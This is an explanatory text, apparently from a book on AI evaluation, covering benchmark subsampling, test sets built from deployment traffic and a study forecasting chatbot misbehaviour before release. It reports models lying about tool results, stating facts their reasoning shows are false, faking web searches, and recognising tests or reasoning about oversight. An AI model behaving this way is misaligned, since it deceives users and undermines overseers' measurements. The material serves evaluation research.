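The observed agreement, *c*obs, is the share of items that both models get right or both get wrong. The expected agreement, *c*exp, is the share if their errors were unrelated. The bank's chatbots A and B, with accuracies of 80% and 76%, agreed on 84% of messages. Unrelated errors would have given 65.6%, so their similarity is 0.53. Nearly every method except the plain random average tended to make larger errors in predicting the full score when the target model was less similar to the source models.

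A new developer's models may still be similar to the source models in this sense. Bowyer and colleagues also tried predicting the scores of whole families of models they had left out, such as all those named Qwen. The average error of mRMR with kernel ridge regression stayed at 1.5 points. The held-out models had abilities within the range of the source models, so greater ability seems to have increased the error more than an unfamiliar family did. Bowyer and colleagues recommend their method for work such as monitoring a model during training, but not for models much better or worse than the source models.

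### Correcting a random sample

*Augmented inverse propensity weighting* (AIPW) holds up better because it uses past models only to adjust a random sample. The evaluator draws *n* items at random and runs the target model on them. They then fit a regression that predicts this model's grade on an item from the source models' grades on the same item, and apply it to the whole benchmark. The estimate is:

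$$\hat s_{\text{AIPW}}=\bar s_{\text{run}}+\Big(1-\frac{n}{N}\Big)\big(\bar g_{\text{not run}}-\bar g_{\text{run}}\big)$$

Here *s̄* is the average grade on the items the evaluator ran, and *ḡ* is the average prediction for each set of items. Suppose the bank's chatbot gets 84% of 50 random items right. The regression predicts an average of 84% for those 50 and 80% for the other 450, which suggests that the 50 items are slightly easier than the rest. The estimate is 84 − 0.9 × 4, or 80.4%. If every prediction were 10 points lower, the averages would be 74% and 70%, and the estimate wouldn't change. Useless predictions would shift the estimate little, if at all, from the average grade on the random items.

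The benefit depends on how well the predictions match the target model's grades. With stronger target models, AIPW beat the random average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues tested, reducing the average error by about 13% with 50 items. With 200 items the reduction was only 2%.

Running more random items is a serious alternative. For stronger models, a random sample of 100 items had an error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 for AIPW with 50 items. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method beats a random sample of twice the size, even for similar models. Their averages only partly support this, because for similar models, ridge regression on 50 random items had a smaller error (2.9 points) than a plain average of 100 items (3.3 points).

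### Avoiding an unlucky draw

A random draw is reliable on average, but an evaluator who reuses one subset for years depends on a single draw. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, show that most draws give small errors and a few give much larger ones. Models tend to find the same items hard, so a subset that happens to be easy raises all their scores together. If *M* models have grades with standard deviation σ and an average correlation ρ, the standard deviation of this common shift is:

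$$s=\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n(N-1)}}\;\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}}$$

Testing more models shrinks the last fraction but does not change ρ. With 50 of 500 items, σ = 0.4 and ρ = 0.4, the standard deviation of the common shift is 5.4 points for one model and 3.9 for five, and it levels off at about 3.4 as the number of models grows. Much of the shift cancels in a paired comparison.

Their method, BestRand, looks for a draw without such a shift:

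1. Draw a pool of items at random, four times as large as the planned subset.
2. Run five *probe models* on the pool and record each one's average.
3. Draw 128 candidate subsets from the pool, and compute each probe model's average on every candidate from the recorded grades.
4. Keep the candidate whose five averages are closest to those for the pool, and run all target models on it.

For a subset of 50 items, the probe models need 1,000 runs in total. The 128 comparisons require no further runs.

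Ling and colleagues tested BestRand on 70 benchmarks. On the 44 text benchmarks, BestRand subsets with 10% of the items had an average error of 2.7 points, compared with 3.2 for an ordinary random draw. By the standard error formula, a random draw would need about 13.5% of the items to match that error. BestRand is therefore useful mainly when many target models will share the subset.

They also tested models that were stronger, newer or from other families than the source models. Anchor Points, *tinyBenchmarks* and the other methods based on past results did worse than a random draw in every case. When the source models were weak and the target models strong, the average error was 1.7 points for BestRand, 2.0 for a random draw and 2.5 for *tinyBenchmarks*. This agrees with the two earlier studies of stronger models, but not with the held-out-family test in which mRMR did well. The number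 of source models may explain the difference. The main experiments with BestRand gave each method only five source models, and methods that learn from past results improved when they had more. With hundreds of source models, Ling and colleagues found that BestRand did about as well as the best of these methods.

Some recent work predicts scores from even less complete records. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) uses stored responses even when earlier models answered different questions. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) studies how to predict scores across 133 benchmarks and uses disagreement between several predictors to help judge how reliable a prediction is. This check would be useful for a new model, because nobody knows the prediction error until someone runs the full benchmark.

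### A production agent

Prediction is easier for developers who test successive versions of one system, because each version usually resembles the last. A study by She and Lin used 574 runs of their 519-question benchmark, collected over 52 days. They used the first 287 runs to choose questions and fit the IRT models, and the later 287 to test the predictions. The table gives the average error in percentage points. The last column shows how well the scores from difficulty strata preserved the ranking of the runs.

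| Questions run | Share of benchmark | Random draw | Difficulty strata | Adaptive, Rasch model | Rank correlation, difficulty strata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19% | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 | 0.930 |
| 200 | 39% | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 0.972 |
| 300 | 58% | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.981 |
| 400 | 77% | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.994 |

The figures for difficulty strata were predicted with gp-IRT, but a simple weighted average did almost as well. A random draw would need about 260 questions to match 200 from the strata. Adaptive testing did better still with an IRT model that estimates several abilities for each run instead of one. Its error was 1.97 points with 100 questions and 1.03 with 200.

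Clustering did worse than a random draw for subsets of 200 or more questions. She and Lin suggest that versions of a single agent show fewer distinct patterns of success and failure than a large collection of different models, which makes the clusters less representative. Sorting by difficulty requires much less from the data. Their subsets were also large shares of a small benchmark, which leaves little room to improve on a random draw.

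Another method, *caching*, skips questions whose results rarely changed in the past week and reuses their old results. When it ran about 20% of the questions, its average error was 7.4 points. But it ranked the runs nearly as well as a random draw of similar size, with a correlation of 0.90. One likely reason is that runs on the same day share the same reused results, so an outdated result shifts their scores equally.

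She and Lin adopted fixed subsets of 100, 200, 300 and 400 questions, stratified by difficulty, even though the best adaptive test was more accurate. An adaptive test must grade each answer before choosing the next question, whereas their system runs many questions in parallel. With fixed subsets, developers also know the cost in advance and can compare two versions question by question.

The subsets also worked on other agents. She and Lin applied them unchanged to 299 runs from five agent families with different tools, harnesses and models. With 200 questions, the average error was 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for a random draw, although the advantage varied between families. For the original agent, shortening the history to one day and 14 runs raised the error only from 1.40 to 1.41 points. They think this may be because the agent was fairly mature and changed little during the study,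 so the result may not apply to an agent under rapid development.

They recommend reselecting the questions and refitting the parameters after any material change to the agent's models, prompts, tools or execution system, or when results on individual questions shift for a sustained period. They also advise running the full benchmark periodically and comparing its score with the estimate, because results on the subset alone can't show how far off the estimate is. For example, the estimate may stay the same if the agent gets worse only on questions outside the subset.

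The study measured average errors and rankings, but not how often a subset would miss a harmful change or raise a false alarm. A company that blocks any release whose score falls by 2 points can't infer those rates from an average error of 1.4. It could find them by applying its rule to both the full and subset scores from past runs.

### Gaps in the full benchmark

All these methods treat the full benchmark score as correct, so a subset that predicts the score accurately also reproduces its errors. The bank's first log left out disputed payments and suspected fraud, so the chatbot's 94% was about 9 points too high for customers' questions as a whole. A subset that predicts the 94% perfectly is also about 9 points too high. Errors from wrong answer keys and leaked items carry over in the same way.

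Even a benchmark drawn at random from the right population has sampling error, which a subset can't reduce. For the chatbot that gets 80% of 500 items right, this error is 1.8 points. A random subset of 100 items adds a prediction error of 3.6 points. Because the variances add, the total standard error is 4.0 points, the same as for 100 items drawn independently from the population. A better method might lower the prediction error to 2 points, for a total of 2.7, but the total can't fall below 1.8. An error bar that covers only the prediction error is therefore too short for a claim about generalized accuracy.

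A subset can also leave out topics that the benchmark does cover. Suppose a revised version of the bank's test has ten fraud questions among its 500 items. A random subset of 50 would include one of them on average, and about a third of such subsets would include none. mRMR could leave them all out if other items predict the total better. The predicted total might still be accurate, because the fraud questions make up only 2% of it, but the bank would learn almost nothing about how its chatbot handles fraud. To find out, it would have to run all ten questions every time and report their results separately.

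## Taking test inputs from real use

So far, the bank's test items have come from a log of chats with human staff. Once the chatbot has been in service for a few months, the bank can draw on the chatbot's deployment traffic instead. This traffic includes messages that question writers rarely think of, such as half a pasted statement followed only by "??". To turn the raw log into a test set, the bank has to decide which records qualify, which ones it may use, what counts as one item and how to treat repeats. Each decision removes some of the traffic, so the score applies only to what remains.

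### What the filters remove

Eligibility rules can remove most of a log. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026), a study of how earlier messages in a conversation affect an AI system's answer, kept 544 of 1,477 commercial conversations. Each had to contain at least two user messages, the last of them 2 to 96 words long. The rules excluded non-English text, closing remarks and contact details. They also excluded high-stakes medical, legal or financial requests, partly because specialists would have had to review the answers. These rules made sense for the study, but at the bank they would remove every customer who asked a single question and most disputes about money.

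Survey statisticians have a formula for the error this causes. If a share *k* of the traffic passes the filters, the average score on all traffic is *k* times the average on the kept messages plus 1 − *k* times the average on the dropped ones. Rearranging gives:

$$\bar s_{\text{kept}}-\bar s_{\text{all}}=(1-k)\,(\bar s_{\text{kept}}-\bar s_{\text{dropped}})$$

Suppose a bank tests its chatbot only on the 37% of messages that pass a filter. If the chatbot gets 90% of those right but only 70% of the others, the test overstates its accuracy by about 13 points. The bank could estimate this error by having authorized staff grade a small random sample of the dropped messages.

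Consent also changes who is in the sample. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected about a million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT models to people who agreed to the release of their chats. People with confidential business probably went elsewhere. Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2026), in *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads*, note that recording the full content of production traffic generally requires explicit consent. They leave such recording to future work and record agents working on benchmark tasks instead.

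Even with consent, evaluators have to protect privacy. They can mask personal details, as Zhao and colleagues did with names, phone numbers and card numbers, but masking can damage an item. If a customer disputes one of two hotel charges and the software replaces both hotel names with the same placeholder, nobody can tell which charge the customer means. *MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants, replaces all the original user queries with new ones, written by language models to keep the same mix of topics, complexity and attachments. This protects users better but loses their own wording, including typos, which lowered scores in *Brittlebench*.

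### Users, conversations or messages

The sampling unit, such as a message or a customer, determines how much each customer counts toward the score. Suppose 90 customers send the chatbot one message each and ten customers send nine each. The ten heavy users send half of the 180 messages. If the chatbot answers 90% of the occasional users' messages correctly and 60% of the heavy users', its accuracy is 75% per message and 87% per customer. The per-message figure helps the bank predict how many wrong answers the chatbot will give, and the per-customer figure describes the average customer's experience.

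*State-Grounded Conditioning* (2026) samples 200 whole sessions from about four weeks of game logs. Each session is a cluster of about five replies. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) takes one segment per person so that nobody counts twice.

That benchmark also shows how stratified sampling can mislead. It draws equal numbers from groups that differ more than twentyfold in size, so one group makes up 3.6% of the population but a third of the sample. An unweighted average describes only the 999 sampled segments, and describing all 18,383 requires weights. *RealCompanion* (2026), which tests whether an assistant uses what it learned in earlier conversations, keeps a proportional sample of 1,227 user messages separate from 373 messages that its builders found by searching for cases that need memory. Only the proportional sample provides rates for the traffic,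 because a pooled figure would describe neither group.

### Repeated requests

Many requests in a log may be nearly identical. Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, built benchmarks from the traffic of more than 200 internal applications at the technology company T-Tech. Programs generated much of this traffic by inserting new details into the same prompt, so a random sample contained many near-duplicates.

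They compared several ways to sample this traffic. A greedy method repeatedly adds the prompt least similar to those already chosen. Their own method masks numbers, identifiers and other variable text, groups prompts that then look nearly identical, and picks varied examples from each group. Each group gets places in the sample in proportion to the square root of its size, so a group of 10,000 prompts gets ten times as many places as a group of 100, instead of 100 times as many. The table shows how varied the chosen prompts were and how far the sample's mix was from production, where 0 means identical.

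| Method | Variety of prompts | Distance in mix of applications | Distance in mix of task types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.653 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Greedy | 0.944 | 0.683 | 0.019 |
| Grouped by template | 0.953 | 0.281 | 0.015 |

Tsymboi and colleagues conclude that grouping by template adds variety without making the sample less representative. This is roughly true for task types but overstated for applications, where the distance rose from 0.001 to 0.281. To estimate a rate for the traffic as a whole, an evaluator can record each group's size and weight the scores by it.

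Some duplicate inputs are worth keeping. An automatic retry of a failed request adds nothing, but if 500 customers ask the same question about a new fee, a wrong answer could reach all of them. In WildChat, one prompt for getting around a chatbot's restrictions appeared 3,903 times, from 211 users. Removing the copies would hide how often people tried it, while keeping them would let a few users dominate the sample.

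### A corporate benchmark and its missing items

About 12% of T-Tech's traffic gives the model tools to call. To test this use, Tsymboi and colleagues sampled 1,000 requests, stratified along four lines:

- *domain*, the subject of the request
- *toolset size*, the number of tools the model can choose from
- *dialogue stage*, how far the conversation has progressed
- *trajectory depth*, how many steps the agent has already taken

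The test's overall score is meant to predict performance in deployment. Many of the tools operate live company systems, so the test checks the model's tool calls without running them. Experts listed the acceptable tools and values for each request.

About 28% of the requests dropped out at this stage, because the experts could not agree on the acceptable calls or the answer was entirely free text, which the program couldn't check. If a model passes 80% of the remaining requests, its pass rate on the full sample could be anywhere from 58%, if it would fail all the dropped ones, to 86%, if it would pass them all. The program also doesn't check the content of free-text values, so a model that drafts an email with a wrong date in the body can still pass.

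A second T-Tech benchmark tests explicit instructions, such as which fields a structured reply must contain. Only about a third of the sampled prompts passed its construction process, which requires a working program to check each instruction. The benchmark therefore covers instructions that are easy to check and tests little of a model's tone or judgment.

Filters applied after stratification can undo it. *RealClawBench* (2026), built from developers' sessions with a coding agent, reduces 450,766 raw calls to 281 test items. Grouping calls into sessions, keeping only those with tool use and cleaning the data left 40,713. The builders set the target mix of tasks at that point, before screening for quality, so that screening could not change what the benchmark represents unnoticed. Final review still removed 133 of 414 candidates. If it removed complicated tasks more often than simple ones,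 the mix still shifted. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the share of tasks in each category before and after review.

A sample of real use also reflects only the period it was drawn from. Tsymboi and colleagues used one month of traffic, to match their production cycle. When they classified requests from a separate period, no task type's share had changed by more than three percentage points. This suggests that the mix of tasks was stable, although requests within a task type can still become harder.

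### Replaying conversations with a new model

A developer about to release a model has no traffic for it yet. It does have conversations between users and the previous model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, use these to forecast how often a new OpenAI model will misbehave. Their method, *deployment simulation*, has five steps:

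1. Sample user messages uniformly from recent traffic. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message, called the *prefix*, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix the grading instructions for every tracked behavior and count how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
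5. After release, apply the same grading to the new model's real traffic and compare.

For the hotel customer, the evaluator might keep the conversation through her third message and have the updated chatbot answer it. The method doesn't simulate her reaction to the new answer. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from two weeks of GPT-5.4 use and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and identifying details were removed. The forecasts cover only part of ChatGPT use because the sample excluded temporary chats, file attachments, OpenAI employees,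 ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, and use through the API or the coding agent Codex.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 behaviors, from disallowed sexual content to lying about tool results. GPT-5 graded the last reply of each conversation. The researchers compared the forecasts with two baselines. The first was a forecast of no change from the previous model's rate. The second, which covers only disallowed content, used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, real user prompts that had caused earlier models to fail.

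### Direction and size of the changes

Williams and colleagues tested how well two methods predict, before a release, whether a behavior will become more or less common. In disallowed-content categories, they found 13 cases across three releases where the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold between successive models. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, including misaligned behavior such as deception, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84% of changes this large.

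The comparison of 12 with seven rests on little data. The methods disagreed in only five cases, all in favor of deployment simulation, and a split this uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time under a sign test. Three of the five cases involve extremist content, for which every model scored 0% on the Challenging Prompts baseline, so the baseline could not predict any change. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, deployment simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times. A developer also doesn't know before release which changes will be large.

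Forecasting the rate itself is harder. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error across the three releases was 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be 15 or about 7. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
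|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting facts that its own reasoning indicates are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Assisting violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Deployment simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would roughly triple. It did worse on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Its forecast for that behavior was 21 times too low, while a forecast of no change would have been about three times too low.

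For the main test, the researchers scored each forecast by its *negative log-likelihood*. If the forecast rate is *p* and the observed rate is θ, the score per reply is:

$$L(p)=-\big[\theta\ln p+(1-\theta)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

A lower score is better, and *L* is lowest when *p* equals θ. The factor θ gives common behaviors more influence than rare ones. Deployment simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse than the no-change forecast's. Three behaviors account for about nine tenths of the net difference. Deployment simulation did worse on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, which outweighed its better score on lying about tools. For behaviors whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, it had the smaller multiplicative error in 8 of 11 cases. For the others it did so in only 3 of 9, since a no-change forecast is already close when rates change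 little.

The forecasts did better against Challenging Prompts, with lower scores for six of nine categories. To convert failure rates on those prompts into production rates, the researchers fitted a curve for each category to data from three earlier models. This method can produce large errors. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the curve predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 11.4. Deployment simulation predicted 12.0.

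### What the team knew when it made the forecasts

The researchers publicly registered their forecasts and statistical tests on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. But the new forecasts came too late for a developer deciding in early March whether to release the model.

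After seeing the outcomes, the team found two errors in the baselines. Correcting them made both baselines stronger. The table shows the *p*-values, the probability of an advantage at least this large if deployment simulation were really no better than the baseline:

| Forecasts | Against no change | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, after release but blind to outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
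| April 20, with corrected baselines | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts made before release did not significantly beat either baseline. Williams and colleagues say the final 0.047 should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. OpenAI's announcement calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered but does not mention the update.

The team also predicted that GPT-5.4 would introduce no new kind of misaligned behavior at a rate above 2.86 per 100,000 conversations. It assumed that there would be at most ten new kinds and that its audit would catch any that appeared at least ten times in the sample of 700,000 conversations. A behavior at the threshold rate should appear about 20 times, and the chance that it appears fewer than ten times is 0.5%. The chance of missing any of ten such behaviors is then at most 5%. The audit found no new kinds. The only evidence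 that it would catch one is that, in hindsight, it would have caught calculator hacking, a relatively common behavior, before GPT-5.1's release. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

### Sources of forecast error

A forecast can be wrong because users of the new model write different messages, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. Let *r*(*X*→*Y*) be the rate when model *X* answers prefixes from model *Y*'s traffic, and *r*(*X*) the real rate after release. The error then splits into two factors:

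$$\frac{r(X\to Y)}{r(X)}=\frac{r(X\to Y)}{r(X\to X)}\times\frac{r(X\to X)}{r(X)}$$

The first factor isolates the change in what users write by comparing two sets of prefixes with the same model in the same simulation. To isolate the difference in conditions, the second compares a simulation of the model on its own traffic with the model's real traffic. The two factors can partly cancel. If the old prefixes raise the rate by half and the simulation cuts it in half, the forecast is only 25% too low. Developers can calculate the factors only after release, when the new model has its own traffic.

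For GPT-5.4, the largest errors, including the 21-fold one, came mainly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, a problem they say they have since fixed. This suggests later forecasts could be much better, though testing this will require another release.

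### Recognizing a test

Models are also less likely to recognize a test when its inputs come from real conversations than when they were written for the test. According to OpenAI, evaluation awareness has already affected the results of alignment tests. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the test will underestimate how often it misbehaves in real use.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, a separate copy of the model classified each conversation or agent run as real use or a test. Second, a monitor checked the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test. Third, another monitor checked for any reasoning about oversight, which they call *metagaming*.

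| Measure | Real traffic | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies it as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |

Simulated traffic was close to real traffic on all three measures, with rates within a factor of 2.6. The separate copy classified 5.1% of the simulated traffic as tests. The traditional evaluations included public and private tests of coding, mathematics and alignment. Most were recognizable as tests from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Real conversations that looked like tests mostly involved homework or users trying out the model.

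The first measure shows what a model can recognize when asked, but not whether it thought about this during the task or changed its behavior as a result. A model may recognize a programming benchmark and still solve the problems normally. The alignment tests are more worrying, because reasoning about oversight appeared in 62% to 76% of runs, and monitors more often judged that this awareness had affected the model's decisions. The second and third measures depend on what the model writes in its reasoning, so they miss anything it leaves out.

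A lower rate of test awareness doesn't always mean that a test is more realistic. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* says that tool errors and other surprises, such as a file someone has since edited, can make a model suspect a test even in real use. A simulation without such problems would then produce less suspicion than real use. The paper's main comparison also used GPT-5.2 on its own earlier conversations, so it doesn't show whether a new model would notice that a different model wrote the previous replies.

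### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder because each step depends on files, websites and databases that may have changed. Running an unreleased agent on the live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The alternative is to have another language model make up the tools' responses.

Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 runs of Codex by OpenAI employees, limited to cases for which they had the full state of the code. GPT-5.5 took the place of GPT-5.4 as the agent, and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. To make the responses realistic, they gave the simulator several aids:

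- the original run, so that an identical command could get an identical result
- the code as it was at the time, in an isolated environment where harmless commands could actually run
- a database of earlier commands and responses
- read-only access to network services

A third model, based on GPT-5.4, then received the real and simulated endings of each run in random order and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

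This shows that one judge couldn't tell the endings apart, not that the simulated agent misbehaves at the right rate. In a more direct check, GPT-5.4 continued its own earlier runs with simulated tools. OpenAI reports that the rates of misbehavior matched the real ones, though only "just about" within the error bars. This tests the simulated environment, but not how well the simulation predicts a new model's behavior when that model takes a different route and the original run offers less guidance.

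Recorded sessions can also make tests more repeatable. Gretz and colleagues replayed agent sessions to measure the load they put on a company's servers. At the 95th percentile, replayed sessions used at most 1.18 times as much input text as the recordings, while new live runs of the same tasks used up to 4.98 times as much. Because their replay keeps the model close to the recorded tool calls, it is useful for planning server capacity but would hide a change in which tools an agent chooses.

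### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside evaluators rarely have access to a developer's logs. WildChat is public, so Williams and colleagues tested whether it could substitute for them. The dataset covers April 2023 to May 2024, and GPT-3.5 wrote the replies in about three quarters of the conversations. In a sample of English conversations, 62% of first messages asked for general assistance or creative writing, and only 7% were about coding. The largest groups of users were in the United States (22%), Russia (16%) and China (10%).

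GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply to 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations. Forecasts from these replies differed from real production rates by an average of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for forecasts from recent OpenAI traffic. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better on a given behavior 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

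Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, examine the errors more closely with five OpenAI models. Although 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, the errors were much larger for six behaviors connected with tools and multi-step tasks, which Sheahan and Carroll put at about 37 times the size of the others. The exact ratio is doubtful, because it can't be on the same scale as their average error of 3.6-fold for all eight misaligned behaviors, which include these six. Larger errors for these six are plausible, however, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

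Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behavior from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, and roughly tripled the error for one behavior, presenting uncertain information as certain. A grader can't easily tell from the answer alone whether a model hid its doubts.

A public dataset lets researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected answers to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models by four developers, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each answer was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in artificial high-stakes scenarios. For those models, the two rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll leave the reason open. Ordinary conversations may reveal something about how models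 behave in high-stakes situations, or Petri's overall scores may also largely reflect common faults, such as making things up.

They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favor OpenAI models. Repeating the comparison with OpenAI's o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but two judges from the same company may share biases.

Public data can also mislead tests of server capacity. When Gretz and colleagues replayed sessions recorded with the models they planned to use, the servers handled only about half as many sessions at once as they did with public recordings. A company that relied on the public recordings would have bought too few servers.

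### Changes in use

A forecast from old traffic assumes that people will keep using the system in roughly the same way. Williams and colleagues compared misbehavior rates from week to week while the same model was in service. For a typical behavior, the rates varied more during one model's time in service than between successive models, but for the behaviors that varied most, the change of model mattered more. Some of the weekly variation may come from system prompt updates rather than from users. The researchers had sampled from long windows to cover seasonal patterns, but concluded that the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts.

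Test inputs drawn from recent traffic miss uses that don't exist yet. Customers who learned that the bank's old chatbot couldn't handle disputed payments will have stopped asking, so its log contains few disputes. If the new version can handle them, those customers may return. Suppose a harmful error occurs in 10 of every 100,000 existing conversations and in 200 of every 100,000 new ones about disputes. If disputes grow to 5% of the traffic, the overall rate is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 200, or 19.5 per 100,000, nearly twice the rate forecast from the old traffic. The bank could write or commission dispute questions and try several possible shares, but it would be guessing at both the questions and the share.

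Williams and colleagues caution that their results come from successive models in one series and don't show that the method would still work after a sudden jump in a model's abilities. Gretz and colleagues make a similar point about company systems, where new agents and tools can make recent validation out of date.

### Developers grading their own forecasts

In Williams and colleagues' study, OpenAI chose the behaviors, ran the simulation, and used its own model to grade both the forecasts and the outcomes. Using one grader for both makes the comparison fair, but it hides errors that affect both sides equally. If the grader misses half of all lies, it might find 100 per 100,000 replies in the simulation and 100 in real traffic. The forecast would look perfect even though the true rate was 200. OpenAI had validated its graders earlier, but detecting deception often depends on a model's written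 reasoning, and future models may reveal less in that reasoning.

The registered forecasts let outsiders check that OpenAI didn't change its tests after seeing the results. But outsiders can't check the reported rates, because the conversations are private and OpenAI publishes only totals. An auditor with access to the logs could have people grade a random sample of the simulated and real replies, including many that OpenAI's grader had marked harmless. Sheahan and Carroll propose that developers compare public datasets, collected with consent, with their private traffic, so that outsiders know which behaviors a public dataset can predict. Outsiders would still have to trust the developer's account of that comparison.

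## Inputs chosen because they are hard or cause failure

If the bank's chatbot handles 98% of messages correctly, a random sample of 500 messages from its traffic contains about ten failures. Staff would spend most of their grading time confirming that the chatbot can answer easy questions. To learn more about its weaknesses, evaluators often choose items that they expect to be difficult. What a score on those items means depends on how they chose them:

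| What selects the item | Example at the bank | What a score means | What it cannot mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert's judgment that it is hard | A specialist writes 200 questions about disputed payments abroad | Accuracy on problems this expert considers hard | Accuracy on customers' questions |
| A current model's failure | Staff keep the messages that the chatbot got wrong | How a model does where that model failed | Overall accuracy, or a fair comparison with that model |
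| A search for failures by people or programs | Testers try many requests to get the chatbot to reveal account details | How well the system withstands this search with this much effort | How often ordinary customers see a failure |
| A failure in past use | Staff collect wrong answers that led to complaints | Whether known failures still occur | How many other failures remain |

Questions that an expert writes without looking at any model's answers don't put a particular model at a disadvantage, but they reflect what the expert thinks is hard. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, warn that experts tend to write about phenomena that researchers already study and consider important. The bank's specialist might write 200 careful questions about disputed payments but none that contain a half-pasted statement followed by "??".

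### Running the failed items again

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 items. A model has a 90% chance of answering each of 500 items correctly and a 50% chance on each of the other 500, so its accuracy on the whole pool is 70%. The evaluator runs every item once and keeps only those the model fails, about 50 of the easier items and 250 of the harder ones, so the model's score on the 300 kept items is 0% in that run.

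If the evaluator runs the same model on the 300 items again, the model should get 45 of the easier ones and 125 of the harder ones right, a score of about 57%. The score rises from 0% because the model failed many of the items partly by bad luck. A developer who compared the two scores would see a large improvement even though the model hadn't changed. The 57% also understates the model's accuracy on the pool, because the filter kept half of the harder items and only a tenth of the easier ones.

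The result also depends on the exact rule for keeping items:

| Items kept | Expected number | Score of the same model on a new run |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 70% |
| Failed at least once in four attempts | 641 | 61% |
| Failed on one attempt | 300 | 57% |
| Failed on all four attempts | 31 | 50% |

Requiring four failures removes nearly all the items the model failed by bad luck, but leaves few items. If the model gave the same answer every time, it would still score 0% on the items it failed.

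*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a set of 544 elementary text and image questions that Google DeepMind released in November 2026, uses a much weaker filter. A starting question qualified if any of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, which gave the models 20 chances to fail. Even if each model had a 98% chance of answering correctly on each try, the question would have a one in three chance of qualifying. This rule makes it less surprising that the top five models now answer 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

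### Unfairness to the filter model and its relatives

Keeping failures is a form of unequal-probability sampling, so the earlier formula for its bias applies. Let *p* be the chance that the filter model answers an item correctly, and *q* the chance for the model under test. An item stays in the set with probability 1 − *p*, and the expected score on the kept items is:

$$\text{score on kept items}=\bar q-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(p_i,q_i)}{1-\bar p}$$

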